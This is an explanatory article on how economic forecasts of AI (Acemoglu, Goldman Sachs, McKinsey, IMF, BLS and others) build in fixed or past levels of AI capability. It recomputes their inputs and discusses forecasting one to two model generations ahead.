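# Why forecasts of AI's economic effects assume today's AI, and how to forecast capabilities one to two years ahead

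## What does it mean for a forecast to assume today's AI?

Economists, banks, consultancies and government agencies publish forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to growth, jobs and business. Most look several years ahead, often ten, and all of them have to assume something about what AI systems can do. Many base that assumption on the systems that existed when the forecaster was writing, or on older ones.

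In a well-known example, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would add no more than 0.66% in total to US productivity over ten years. He took his list of the tasks that AI can affect from ratings that other researchers first published in 2023 and produced with help from GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. To estimate the saving on each task, he averaged the results of two trials, one with customer-service agents and one with people doing professional writing. Arnon (2025) notes in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* that the writing trial tested ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from November 2022. Acemoglu's forecast runs to about 2034, when that model will be almost twelve years old.

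A forecast that assumes today's AI is a fixed-capability forecast. Its inputs describe AI as it was at the time of writing or earlier. Capability means what an AI system can do when someone uses it competently, whether or not anyone does. A model that can review a contract has that capability even if no law firm has bought it.

### From capability to economic effect

Every forecast of AI's effects contains the same chain of steps, though many forecasters write down only some of them.

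1. What AI can do, which is capability.
2. Which tasks that covers. Task exposure is the share of work tasks, usually weighted by wages, that the forecaster judges AI able to do or speed up substantially.
3. How widely people use it. Adoption is the share of firms, workers or pieces of work that actually use AI, and diffusion is the spread of adoption over time.
4. The gain per task, meaning the time or money saved each time somebody uses AI.
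5. The effect on output or jobs. For output the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

Exposure is a judgement, so estimates of it can differ a good deal even when they assume the same AI. Acemoglu found 20% of US labour tasks exposed. Arnon, of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, started from the same ratings and found 40% of labour income exposed. Most of the gap comes from tasks that AI could do 50% to 90% of, which Arnon counted and Acemoglu left out.

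Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the institute of the AI company Anthropic, turn the chain into a multiplication:

TFP gain ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × share of those tasks' instances done with AI × saving per instance

In the middle of the three scenarios, AI at the start of 2030 affects 30% of the economy's tasks, and people use it on 40% of the instances of those tasks, where an instance is a single performance, such as one contract review. Each use lowers the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. Multiplying by labour's share of income, 0.6, converts a share of paid work into a share of the whole economy. The product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032, so total factor productivity (TFP) is about 3% higher than it would be without AI. A jobs forecast also needs an estimate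 of how often AI does the task outright and how often it helps a worker do it. In this model that split doesn't affect the TFP gain, but it changes how many workers have to look for other occupations.

Capability enters the multiplication indirectly, through the share of tasks affected and the saving per use, and probably through adoption too, since people have more reason to adopt a tool that works well. A forecaster who copies the task share and the saving from earlier studies has therefore implicitly made a capability forecast. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point, calling such forecasts "unavoidably" joint forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will spread.

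A few models do try to forecast the first step. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, starts with computing power and algorithms, uses them to derive how much work AI can automate, and then calculates growth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists fourteen forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025, with estimates of extra growth ranging from 0.07% a year (Acemoglu) to 30% a year (*GATE*). Those two forecasts differ in many ways besides how they treat capability, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of that one assumption.

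### Three ways of tying a forecast to the present

A forecast most plainly assumes today's AI when it holds the level of AI fixed. Cunningham (2025) writes in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities. Acemoglu's forecast is the standard example, though it doesn't fit that description exactly. He notes that the task ratings allow for anticipated improvements, including software that developers would build on top of language models, so his list of tasks isn't strictly limited to what GPT-4 could do. But the saving per task comes directly from the early trials.

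Other forecasters assume that AI will improve, but only at tasks it can already do. Arnon assumes that the average saving in labour costs grows from 25% to 40% over the coming decades, but keeps the ratings of which tasks AI can do fixed. AI's yearly contribution to productivity growth in Arnon's forecast still rises from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to 0.18 in 2030, because more businesses adopt AI, the savings grow, and the industries that use AI most expand faster than the rest. A forecast can therefore show AI's economic effect growing without assuming that AI will become able to do new tasks.

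*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment that illustrates what this approach leaves out. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, most of them with one of thirteen AI models and some with none. AI raised their earnings by $1.58 a minute on analytical and writing tasks. On tasks that took several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was $0.34 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, which probably reduced the gain on these multi-step tasks. A later model might make the analysis faster still, or it might become useful for the multi-step work. A forecast that only increases the savings on tasks AI already helps with would miss the gains from multi-step work.

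A forecast can also project an old rate of improvement. This is common with the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled human takes to complete each of a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) gives GPT-4 a time horizon of 4 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against misreading this number as how long an AI can work unattended. It measures how long a skilled human would take, and the model may need more or less time.

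The doubling time is how long a steadily growing quantity, such as the time horizon, takes to double. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) mentions METR's estimate of about seven months, adds that the doubling time may have fallen to as little as three, and then assumes six for simplicity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes METR's later figures, a doubling every 196 days over 2019–2025 but every 131 days since 2023. Because growth compounds, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 13 over two years, and the faster one by about 48. Projecting a past rate does allow for AI to improve, but the forecast then depends on which past period the forecaster chose.

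The time horizon covers software work. For a broader measure, forecasters can use Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The same caution applies to extending its trend.

Real forecasts mix these approaches. Merali keeps the list of tasks fixed for the whole decade, using Acemoglu's task share (19.9% before rounding), but assumes the time a task takes will keep falling by 8% a year over those ten years, the rate found in the experiment.

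A forecaster who does not want to bet on any one path for AI can make a conditional forecast, which is a forecast of what will happen if a stated scenario comes true. Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI company staff and others to forecast growth, first without assuming a scenario and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. They told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how many people use it. Korinek and colleagues also use scenarios, without assigning them probabilities. Conditional forecasts make the assumption about capability visible, but a reader who has to make a decision still needs to know how likely each scenario is.

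### Fixed inputs are not the same as "anchoring"

Calling such forecasts "anchored" to today's AI uses the word more broadly than psychologists do, who use it for the pull of a first number on later estimates. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who had seen 10 and 45 among those who had seen 65, even though the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

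Holding capability fixed is a modelling choice, stated in an equation or a table of assumptions where a reader can find it and change it. An economist may make this choice while fully expecting better AI models, for instance because nobody has measured what those models will save. A forecaster can also anchor on today's AI, which means starting from what it does now and adjusting too little, usually without noticing. Even someone who predicts rapid progress may do this, and it would not show up in the list of assumptions.

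### One to two generations ahead, counted from late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model generation is the step from one major release to its clearly more capable successor. Generations vary in length, and the numbers in product names are only a rough guide to them.

Google has been the most regular, with 11 or 12 months between generations: the first Gemini came out in December 2023, Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, Gemini 3 in November 2025 and the first Gemini 4 models in autumn 2026. Anthropic took 14 months to go from Claude 3 (March 2024) to Claude 4 (May 2025). OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5 (August 2025), but in September 2024 it released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, which was clearly better than GPT-4 on many problems. GPT-6 followed GPT-5 within 15 months.

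At these intervals, a generation lasts 11 to 18 months. As of December 2026, the next generation should arrive by mid-2028 at the latest, and more likely around the end of 2027. The one after that would come around the end of 2028 at Google's pace, or in 2029 at a slower one. A span of 12 to 24 months therefore covers one generation, or two if the developers keep up their recent pace.

Many organisations commit money and people over about the same span. Companies commonly settle next year's budget in the autumn, and a software contract or new training programme often runs for a year or more beyond that. US government agencies are now preparing their requests for the fiscal year that ends in September 2028, 21 months from now. At least one new generation of AI will come out before such a plan ends. The evidence available to planners ages just as quickly. Brookings' *Research on AI and the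 labor market* cautions that even robust conclusions about how the current generation of models affects work could soon be obsolete.

The economic effects of new models may appear later than the models themselves. Anton Korinek, an economist at Anthropic, says in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities increase, how fast the technology spreads and how large the productivity gains are. But in the scenarios by Korinek and his colleagues, modest and extreme change diverge almost entirely after 2027, when budgets for 2028 will mostly be settled.

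## How does a fixed level of AI enter a growth forecast?

Acemoglu's forecast is simple enough to check by hand, and several later forecasters reused its formula and some of its numbers. The forecast uses an economic result called Hulten's theorem. If costs fall by some percentage in one part of the economy, productivity in the whole economy rises by about that percentage times the part's share of gross domestic product (GDP). For example, a 10% saving in activities that make up 5% of GDP raises overall productivity by about 0.5%.

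Applying the theorem to AI takes four inputs:

1. AI can affect 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by wages.
2. Using AI is profitable in 23% of those tasks. Multiplying 0.20 by 0.23 gives 0.046, so AI affects tasks worth 4.6% of GDP within ten years.
3. In those tasks, AI saves 27% of the labour cost.
4. Labour accounts for 53.5% of what the tasks cost, and capital such as equipment and buildings for the rest. The saving in total cost is therefore 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144, or 14.4%.

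The ten-year gain in TFP is 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%, about 0.064% a year. Some writers, including Cunningham (2025) in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, give 0.71%, which comes from the April 2024 working paper. The version published in *Economic Policy* has 0.66%. A labour share of 0.57 instead of 0.535 would account for the difference.

Acemoglu also gives a lower figure, 0.53%, which assumes that AI will save less on tasks that are hard to learn. GDP rises by more than TFP, because firms invest more when productivity goes up. He expects AI to add between 0.93% and 1.16% to GDP over the ten years, or as much as 1.56% with a large investment boom.

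The formula has no term for improvements in AI. A forecaster can account for them only by changing the inputs, each of which describes AI at a particular date.

### The task ratings assume a language model from early 2023

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated the 19,265 tasks in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Under its main rubric, a task counts as exposed if AI could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. The paper separates tasks where a chatbot alone would be enough from tasks that would also need software built around the language model, such as a legal research tool. About 15% of tasks were exposed with a chatbot alone, rising to between 47% and 56% with the extra software.

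Raters following the rubric had to imagine a model like those in ChatGPT, which then belonged to the GPT-3.5 family. Eloundou and colleagues add that what they had already seen of GPT-4 strongly influenced their thinking.

The 20% comes from a companion measure in the same research, for which GPT-4 estimated the portion of each task that AI could complete with the help of such software. Acemoglu wanted to count tasks where that portion was above 50%, so he dropped every task with a score of 0.5 or less. But Arnon points out that a score of 0.5 on this scale covers anything between 50% and 90%, so Acemoglu also dropped the tasks in that range.

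The ratings therefore include software that nobody had built yet, but the language model inside that software stays at the level of early 2023. Eloundou and colleagues set out to measure "what is technically feasible now" and warned that new capabilities could bring more tasks within reach. They didn't predict when any of the effects would arrive, and Acemoglu added the ten-year period.

### The 23% describes computer vision at 2023 prices

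A task that AI can do may still be cheaper to leave to a person. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated how often this is true for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for defects or reading medical scans. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of an AI system with the same accuracy, and compared that cost with the cost of the labour the system would replace.

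One example is a bakery with five bakers, who spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. Across US businesses, 23% of the pay for vision tasks went to tasks that were worth the cost of automating.

This estimate uses the costs of the time, $0.34 an hour for computing (a cloud price from April 2023) and $1.77 million to build a system (from an earlier case study). Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share of vision tasks that firms can profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues describe it as the share at "today's costs" and simulate the future separately. In their simulations, AI becomes the cheaper option for half of vision tasks by 2026 if the cost of a system falls by 50% a year, but is still the cheaper option for less than half in 2042 if the cost falls by 10% a year.

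Acemoglu tested how falling costs would change his result. He assumed a decline of 10% a year, which raises the 23% to as much as 30% and the ten-year TFP gain to about 0.9%. He called this rate "quite aggressive" because cheaper chips don't make programmers or data cheaper. Sensitivity tests by Svanberg and colleagues support that reasoning, since engineering and data costs mattered more than the price of computing. But 10% is the slowest of the three rates they simulated; the others were 20% and 50%.

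A bigger weakness is that Acemoglu applied the result for vision tasks to all work exposed to AI, which is 20% of work. Vision tasks account for only 1.6% of pay in US businesses outside farming. He acknowledged that extending the result this way was "not an innocuous step" and said he had no other source for the number.

The 23% is low mainly because each firm in the model pays for its own system. If one system could serve the whole economy, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for 88% of vision-task wages. Svanberg and colleagues doubt that sellers of vision systems can reach that scale soon, since firms are slow to buy, reluctant to share data, and often need slightly different systems. Language models are already much closer to the shared case, because one company trains a model and many firms pay to use it. Svanberg and colleagues agree that language carries over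 between settings better than vision does, though they expect many firms to need versions customised with information about their products.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), which shares four of the earlier paper's five authors, revises the estimate by letting firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to a worker. When each firm builds its own system, automation is profitable for about 11% of vision-task wages, most of it through partial automation. When one system serves the whole economy, the share of vision-task wages is 99.6%. The profitable share therefore depends heavily on how widely firms share systems, and a forecaster who copies the earlier 23% figure makes an assumption about that sharing without discussing it.

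### The 27% comes from trials of early AI tools

Acemoglu estimated the saving per task by averaging speed gains of 40% and 14%. The 40% comes from the writing trial, in which people used ChatGPT-3.5 for jobs of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a short report. The 14% comes from the customer-service trial, in which a custom-built tool suggested replies that agents could copy and paste. That study came out in 2023, so the tool dates from 2023 or earlier.

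Acemoglu left one well-known trial out of the average. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports that programmers with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, wrote a simple web server in JavaScript 55.8% faster than those without it. According to *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), the experiment took place in 2022, when Copilot ran on a descendant of GPT-3. Acemoglu thought the task was too well defined, and too close to Copilot's training material, to represent other work. Including the trial raises the average saving to 36% and the ten-year gain to 0.89%.

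In all these trials, AI helped a person who kept doing the job, whereas the 23% is the share of vision work where replacing the person is profitable. Multiplying the 23% by the saving from the trials applies that saving only to tasks where replacement is profitable, but assistance can be worthwhile on other tasks too. For example, a $20 subscription that speeds up a baker's paperwork can be worth buying even if no system could profitably take over the paperwork. The mismatch probably makes the estimated share of affected tasks too low, although nobody had a better figure in 2024.

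### What happens with other inputs

The table below shows the ten-year gain for other input values, with labour's share kept at 0.535. The rows illustrate how the formula's result changes with its inputs and are not forecasts.

| Inputs | Exposed tasks | Profitable share | Labour saving | Ten-year TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, as published | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Customer-service trial only | 20% | 23% | 14% | 0.34% |
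| Writing trial only | 20% | 23% | 40% | 0.98% |
| Exposure from Arnon | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Separate systems, from Li and colleagues | 20% | 11% | 27% | 0.3% |
| One shared system, from Svanberg and colleagues | 20% | 88% | 27% | 2.5% |
| Half of exposed tasks profitable, larger saving | 20% | 50% | 40% | 2.1% |
| The same, with exposure doubled | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.3% |

Acemoglu observed that his result would change much only if the share of affected tasks were larger, and the table supports this. Using one trial rather than another changes the gain by a few tenths of a percentage point, while changing the profitable share alone can raise it from 0.3% to 2.5%.

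Because the formula multiplies its inputs, errors in the same direction compound. A better model would probably be useful for more tasks, be worth buying for a larger share of them, and save more on each one. If each of the three inputs rose by half, the result would be about 3.4 times as large.

The list of exposed tasks also limits the result. Even if AI did every exposed task at no cost, the formula would give 0.20 × 0.535, or about 11% over ten years. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it is less reliable for a change this large. A forecaster who expects more has to lengthen the list of tasks or add something the formula leaves out, such as AI speeding up research.

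### Who reused the formula, and what they changed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) stayed closest to Acemoglu's original forecast. In 2025, Misch and colleagues forecast that AI would raise productivity in Europe by about 1% in total over five years. Cunningham lists their main inputs as 19.9% exposure, a 23% adoption rate and a 27% labour saving, which are Acemoglu's numbers. These alone would give about 0.7%, so the IMF's preferred scenario must use a higher value somewhere. The IMF economists chose five years over ten because they thought the framework could not capture AI's longer-term effects. They also estimated that regulation could cut Europe's gains by over 30% if it halved exposure in the jobs and industries it covers.

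In a paper for the European Central Bank (ECB), Bergeaud and colleagues kept the framework but had GPT-4 reassess 16,937 tasks. Their baseline for the euro area is 3.5% over ten years, or 2.9% after adjusting for how well prepared each country is to use AI. That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure for the United States.

At the OECD, Filippucci, Gal and Schief assumed a 30% cost saving and accounted for links between industries. When AI makes one industry more productive, its customers' costs also fall, which raises the total gain. But industries with slow productivity growth then take up a larger share of the economy, which lowers it. Cunningham reports that they estimated 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year in the United States. A follow-up on the G7 countries put the labour productivity gain at 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year where exposure to AI is high,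 and up to half lower in several other members.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with figures from different studies. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year. Acemoglu gives almost the same number for the whole decade, so the two forecasts, both from 2024, differ about tenfold despite using the same formula. Aghion and Bunel cite evidence that workers with an AI assistant were 14% more productive in the first month and about 25% more productive after three months. A forecaster who uses the later figure gets a larger saving from the same AI.

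In the Penn Wharton model, Arnon adds a timetable by assuming that businesses will adopt AI about as fast as they adopted personal computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40% to 50% of workers were using by the end of the first decade. AI then affects just under 10% of GDP over time, and about 15% after two decades, because exposed industries grow faster and AI becomes profitable for more tasks. In the model, TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075.

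AI improves in this forecast, but slowly. The average labour saving starts at 25%, based on seven studies from 2023 to 2025, and takes decades to reach 40%. Participants in the writing trial had already reached 40% with ChatGPT-3.5. That trial covered only one kind of task, which was unusually well suited to AI, so an average of 40% across the economy would still be a real advance. But it is a modest improvement to expect from several decades of new models.

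The 23% figure has taken on a different meaning in each forecast that reuses it. Svanberg and colleagues estimated it as the share of vision-task pay worth automating at 2023 costs. Acemoglu uses it as the share of all exposed tasks that AI can profitably do within ten years. Arnon uses it as the share that firms will eventually automate, and then lets the profitable share rise. The IMF lists it among its inputs as an adoption rate. Only the original estimate is based on data.

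### Do most forecasts assume no further progress?

Cunningham claims that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities, which can be checked against his table of fourteen forecasts. Two of them clearly allow for growing capabilities: *GATE*, and a 2024 paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the range of tasks that machines can do expands exponentially. Cunningham records 30% and 18% of extra growth a year for these two. The other twelve, including early forecasts by Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, range from 0.07% to 2.8%.

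"No growth" is often too strong a description of those twelve. Acemoglu counts software that developers had yet to build, and Arnon lets both the saving and the profitable share increase. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. That number is fixed, but one of their scenarios adds a percentage point to annual growth to account for faster innovation.

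Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate without task ratings. They asked what would happen if AI raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s (1.3 points a year) or as digital technology did in the United States around 2000 (0.8 points). Both technologies were improving during those years, so the comparison includes an unspecified amount of improvement in AI. Cunningham's summaries of the OECD papers give the assumed saving but not which AI the exposure figures describe, so they aren't evidence for or against the claim.

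Acemoglu and Arnon both keep the list of tasks as Eloundou's team drew it up in 2023, and so does the IMF where it reuses the 19.9% figure. None of these forecasts adds tasks to the list as new models come out.

The table also contains fewer independent judgements than forecasts. The IMF, ECB and Penn Wharton forecasts all build on Acemoglu's framework. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, took its figure for AI's effect on productivity, 1.5 points a year, from earlier work, including Goldman Sachs's. If the original inputs are out of date, several later forecasts are wrong for the same reason. The rows are not all directly comparable, because some refer to TFP and others to labour productivity or GDP, which usually rise by more.

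### How Acemoglu defends the estimate

Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper bound, and much of his case is that adoption will be slow. Fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and many exposed tasks are in small and medium-sized firms, which he expects to be slow to change. Firms also have to reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. He cites research suggesting that this took at least twenty years for digital technologies. If AI takes as long, ten years may be too short for even the 14.4% cost saving to appear. This argument could be right even if models improve quickly.

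Acemoglu's other main argument is that the remaining tasks are harder. A task is easy for AI to learn if it has a clear measure of success and a simple rule for achieving it, as in keeping equipment service records. Interviewing credit card applicants is hard because the right decision depends on context and nobody can readily score the result. A model therefore has to learn it by imitating people. His research assistant sorted a sample of 500 exposed tasks by hand, and an algorithm trained on that sample classified the rest. Weighted by wages, about 73% of the exposed tasks were classified as easy.

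Nobody had measured what AI saves on the hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumed 7% of labour cost, half the saving in the customer-service trial. This is where the 0.53% comes from:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

The first product covers easy tasks, worth 3.3% of GDP, and the second covers hard ones, worth 1.3%.

The distinction is reasonable, but the 7% is a guess about capability based on a tool from 2023 or earlier. It also matters less than his attention to it suggests, because moving from 7% to the full 27% on hard tasks adds only 0.13 percentage points over ten years. The forecast stays low because it counts AI as affecting just 4.6% of GDP.

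The sum leaves out some possible effects. In 2024, Acemoglu excluded AI's effect on science because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years, which was also a forecast of capability. He also left out new kinds of work that AI might create for people, because he thought the industry was concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* he asks where such tasks would come from and answers, "I don't think we know those yet".

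Acemoglu's wording may be the best defence of his approach. He writes that TFP will be 0.66% higher than it would be without "the current suite of AI and computer vision advances". Read literally, this estimates what the AI of about 2023 will have added by 2034 and excludes models released in between. That is a legitimate thing to estimate, and the trials are suitable evidence for it. But he also compares the figure with Goldman Sachs's and McKinsey's forecasts for AI as a whole, and later forecasters have used his framework to project AI's effects as far ahead as 2075.

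## Do business, jobs and government projections do the same?

Many forecasts of AI's effects on companies, jobs and public budgets come from banks, consultancies and government agencies that use their own methods instead of Acemoglu's formula. Most state their assumptions somewhere. Some forecasts are based on AI already on sale, while others assume better AI or project a past rate of progress forward.

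### Goldman Sachs chose a difficulty level

In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* (March 2023), Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for ten years. They used O*NET, the same catalogue of occupations that Eloundou's team used, but worked with its 39 broad work activities instead of its thousands of individual tasks. O*NET describes the difficulty of each activity on a seven-point scale. The economists judged that AI could affect 13 of the activities and assumed that it could handle them up to level 4. Their appendix gives examples:

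| Activity | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting information | Follow a standard blueprint | Review a budget | Study international tax laws |
| Processing information | Calculate shipping costs | Calculate adjustments for insurance claims | Compile data for a complex scientific report |
| Administration | Complete routine paperwork | Complete a small business's tax forms | Run employee benefits at a large firm |

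They left out jobs that are mostly physical or outdoors and found that AI could do about a quarter of US work. They treated a job as replaced if AI could do at least half of it, which covered 7% of employment, and as assisted if AI could do 10% to 49% of it, which covered 63%. Growth then comes from savings on replaced workers, higher output from assisted workers, and the new jobs that most replaced workers eventually find.

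Level 4 was beyond the AI available in March 2023. GPT-4 was 12 days old, and an accountant probably could not have trusted it with a company's tax forms. The economists wrote about what would happen "if generative AI delivers on its promised capabilities", so theirs isn't strictly a fixed-capability forecast. But their baseline keeps AI at level 4 for all ten years, even though they expected AI to advance rapidly and noted that the computing power used to train AI models had been doubling about every six months.

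Those ten years may also start late, because they begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. Businesses took about 20 years to reach that point with the electric motor and the personal computer. If generative AI takes as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the ten years would run from about 2042 to 2052. A later Goldman Sachs forecast, *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, expected a much earlier start, with AI adding 0.4 percentage points to US growth by 2034. It is also based on the finding that AI could automate about 25% of work in advanced economies.

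The 2023 forecast used five studies from 2019 to 2022 to estimate how much more workers assisted by AI would produce. The studies covered companies that had adopted AI that predated generative AI, and the median gain was 2.6 percentage points a year. The economists cautioned that generative AI is different enough to make these results hard to extrapolate.

Goldman also tested other assumptions. If AI only reaches level 2, the extra growth falls from 1.5 points a year to 0.3, and if it reaches level 6, the extra growth rises to 2.9. Spreading the gains over 20 years instead of ten lowers the extra growth to 0.7, and over 30 years to 0.5. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the gap between Goldman's forecast and the OECD's lower one to disagreement over how quickly the economy can absorb AI. In Goldman's scenarios, though, the assumed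 capability changes the result at least as much as the speed of adoption. This comparison is rough, because nobody can say whether a change of two difficulty levels is bigger than a ten-year delay.

Going from level 4 to level 6 raises the share of work that AI can do by only two percentage points, from 25% to 27%, but nearly doubles the extra growth. A likely reason is that more jobs pass the halfway mark at which the economists treat them as replaced. Some level 6 examples, such as studying international tax laws, are now ordinary uses of AI. Another level 6 example, ruling on a complicated court motion, depends on legal authority as well as ability.

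Goldman's economists left this out of the bank's baseline forecast in 2023 because they were too unsure about both capability and adoption. The bank's staff also disagree about capability. In a Goldman Sachs report (2024), the analyst Jim Covello argued that AI isn't designed to solve the complex problems that would justify its cost, while Briggs remained optimistic.

Forecasts of spending on AI are easier to score than forecasts of its effects, if they have a date. Hatzius and colleagues calculated in 2023 that US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030 if it grew as fast as software investment did in the 1990s. The 2024 report forecast that technology companies and others would spend over $1 trillion "in coming years", which sets no deadline. Even a correct spending forecast would show only that the forecaster understood how much companies would invest, not what AI would be able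 to do.

### McKinsey used expected AI in 2023 and existing AI in 2025

The McKinsey Global Institute, McKinsey's research arm, has done more than most forecasters to predict when AI will improve. *The economic potential of generative AI* (June 2023) estimates when technology will match people at each of 18 capabilities that work requires, such as understanding language and recognising emotions. It then adds the time firms need to build systems, find them worth the cost and adopt them. By this method, firms could automate half of today's work activities at some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. McKinsey's estimate from before generative AI had a midpoint about a decade later.

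This forecast allows for improvement in AI, and the revision shows how quickly such dates can change. Cunningham lists its growth estimate as a still modest 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year from generative AI, compared with Goldman's 1.5. A forecaster can expect much better AI and still predict a small effect if they expect adoption to be slow enough.

In its latest, narrower update, *Agents, robots, and us* (November 2025), McKinsey estimated that "currently demonstrated technologies" could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. According to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, software agents could automate 44% of work hours and robots 13%. McKinsey added that automating more would require machines to have human capabilities they still lack.

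The 57% figure describes AI in 2025 and is not a forecast of job losses. But eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs* also reports McKinsey's estimate that AI and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion of economic value in the United States by 2030 if organisations prepare their staff and redesign how they work. These conditions don't include any improvement in AI.

McKinsey's estimate also shows that assuming current technology doesn't always make a forecast low. Its 57% is more than twice Goldman's 25%, even though Goldman assumed AI better than any then available. Part of the difference comes from robots, which Goldman left out of its main estimate. Including them raises Goldman's figure to 35%.

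According to *A World with Smart AI but Not Human-Level AI* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, most optimistic growth forecasts from banks and consultancies do not assume artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly everything a human worker can. These forecasts could still assume substantial progress beyond the chatbots of 2023.

Employer surveys instead leave each employer to assume what AI will be able to do. For its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, the World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers, and 86% expected AI and information processing to transform their business by 2030. One employer may have pictured the chatbot its staff already use and another a system that can run a department, but the published percentages combine their answers.

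### The US jobs projections assume the past rate of progress

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year employment projections every year. Its *Employment Projections* (2026), released on 27 August, shows jobs growing from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, an increase of 3.5%, compared with 10.9% over the previous decade.

BLS assumes that technology and labour productivity will improve in line with "the historical experience". Its projections therefore allow for progress, but at the past rate for the whole economy, which is far slower than the recent rate of improvement in AI models. BLS writes that if technology advanced much faster than before, its methods would be "unlikely to yield reasonable results". It describes the projections as what would happen under stated assumptions, not as a forecast of what will happen.

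Readers can learn almost nothing about AI from the total number of jobs in these projections, because BLS derives the total from the size of the labour force and assumes full employment in the final year. If AI made every industry equally more productive, the model would show higher output and the same number of jobs. If AI affected industries differently, it could change how jobs are divided among them, but BLS says it has no data from which to estimate those differences and that guessing would be "highly speculative".

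BLS does adjust its projections for individual occupations when it finds convincing evidence. It projects that office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, a 4.0% decline, partly because of AI. It also projects that data scientist jobs will grow by 34.6%, partly because firms need people to build and improve AI systems. BLS says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that its research covered language models, image and video generation, and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), so the adjustments reflect more than the chatbots of 2023. But when a technology is already affecting jobs, BLS asks whether the effect will grow as more firms adopt it, stay constant, or shrink once firms have realised the benefits. That question covers growth from wider adoption but not from improvements in the technology itself. For newer technologies that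 are harder to assess, the agency makes assumptions.

Alongside the 2026 projections, BLS published a table that sorts 831 occupations into four categories of exposure to AI. It combines three theoretical measures of what AI could do and two measures of how people have used it. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* states that the theoretical measures assume AI available "no later than mid-2023". One dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and the other two are ratings by Eloundou's team and ratings by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

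The two usage measures are newer, but one still depends on the 2023 ratings. Anthropic's measure draws on work that people gave its Claude models in 2025, but it counts a task only if Eloundou's team had rated it as one that AI could speed up. It would miss any other task that AI became useful for after 2023, however often people used Claude for it. Microsoft's measure uses mostly 2024 data from its Copilot assistant.

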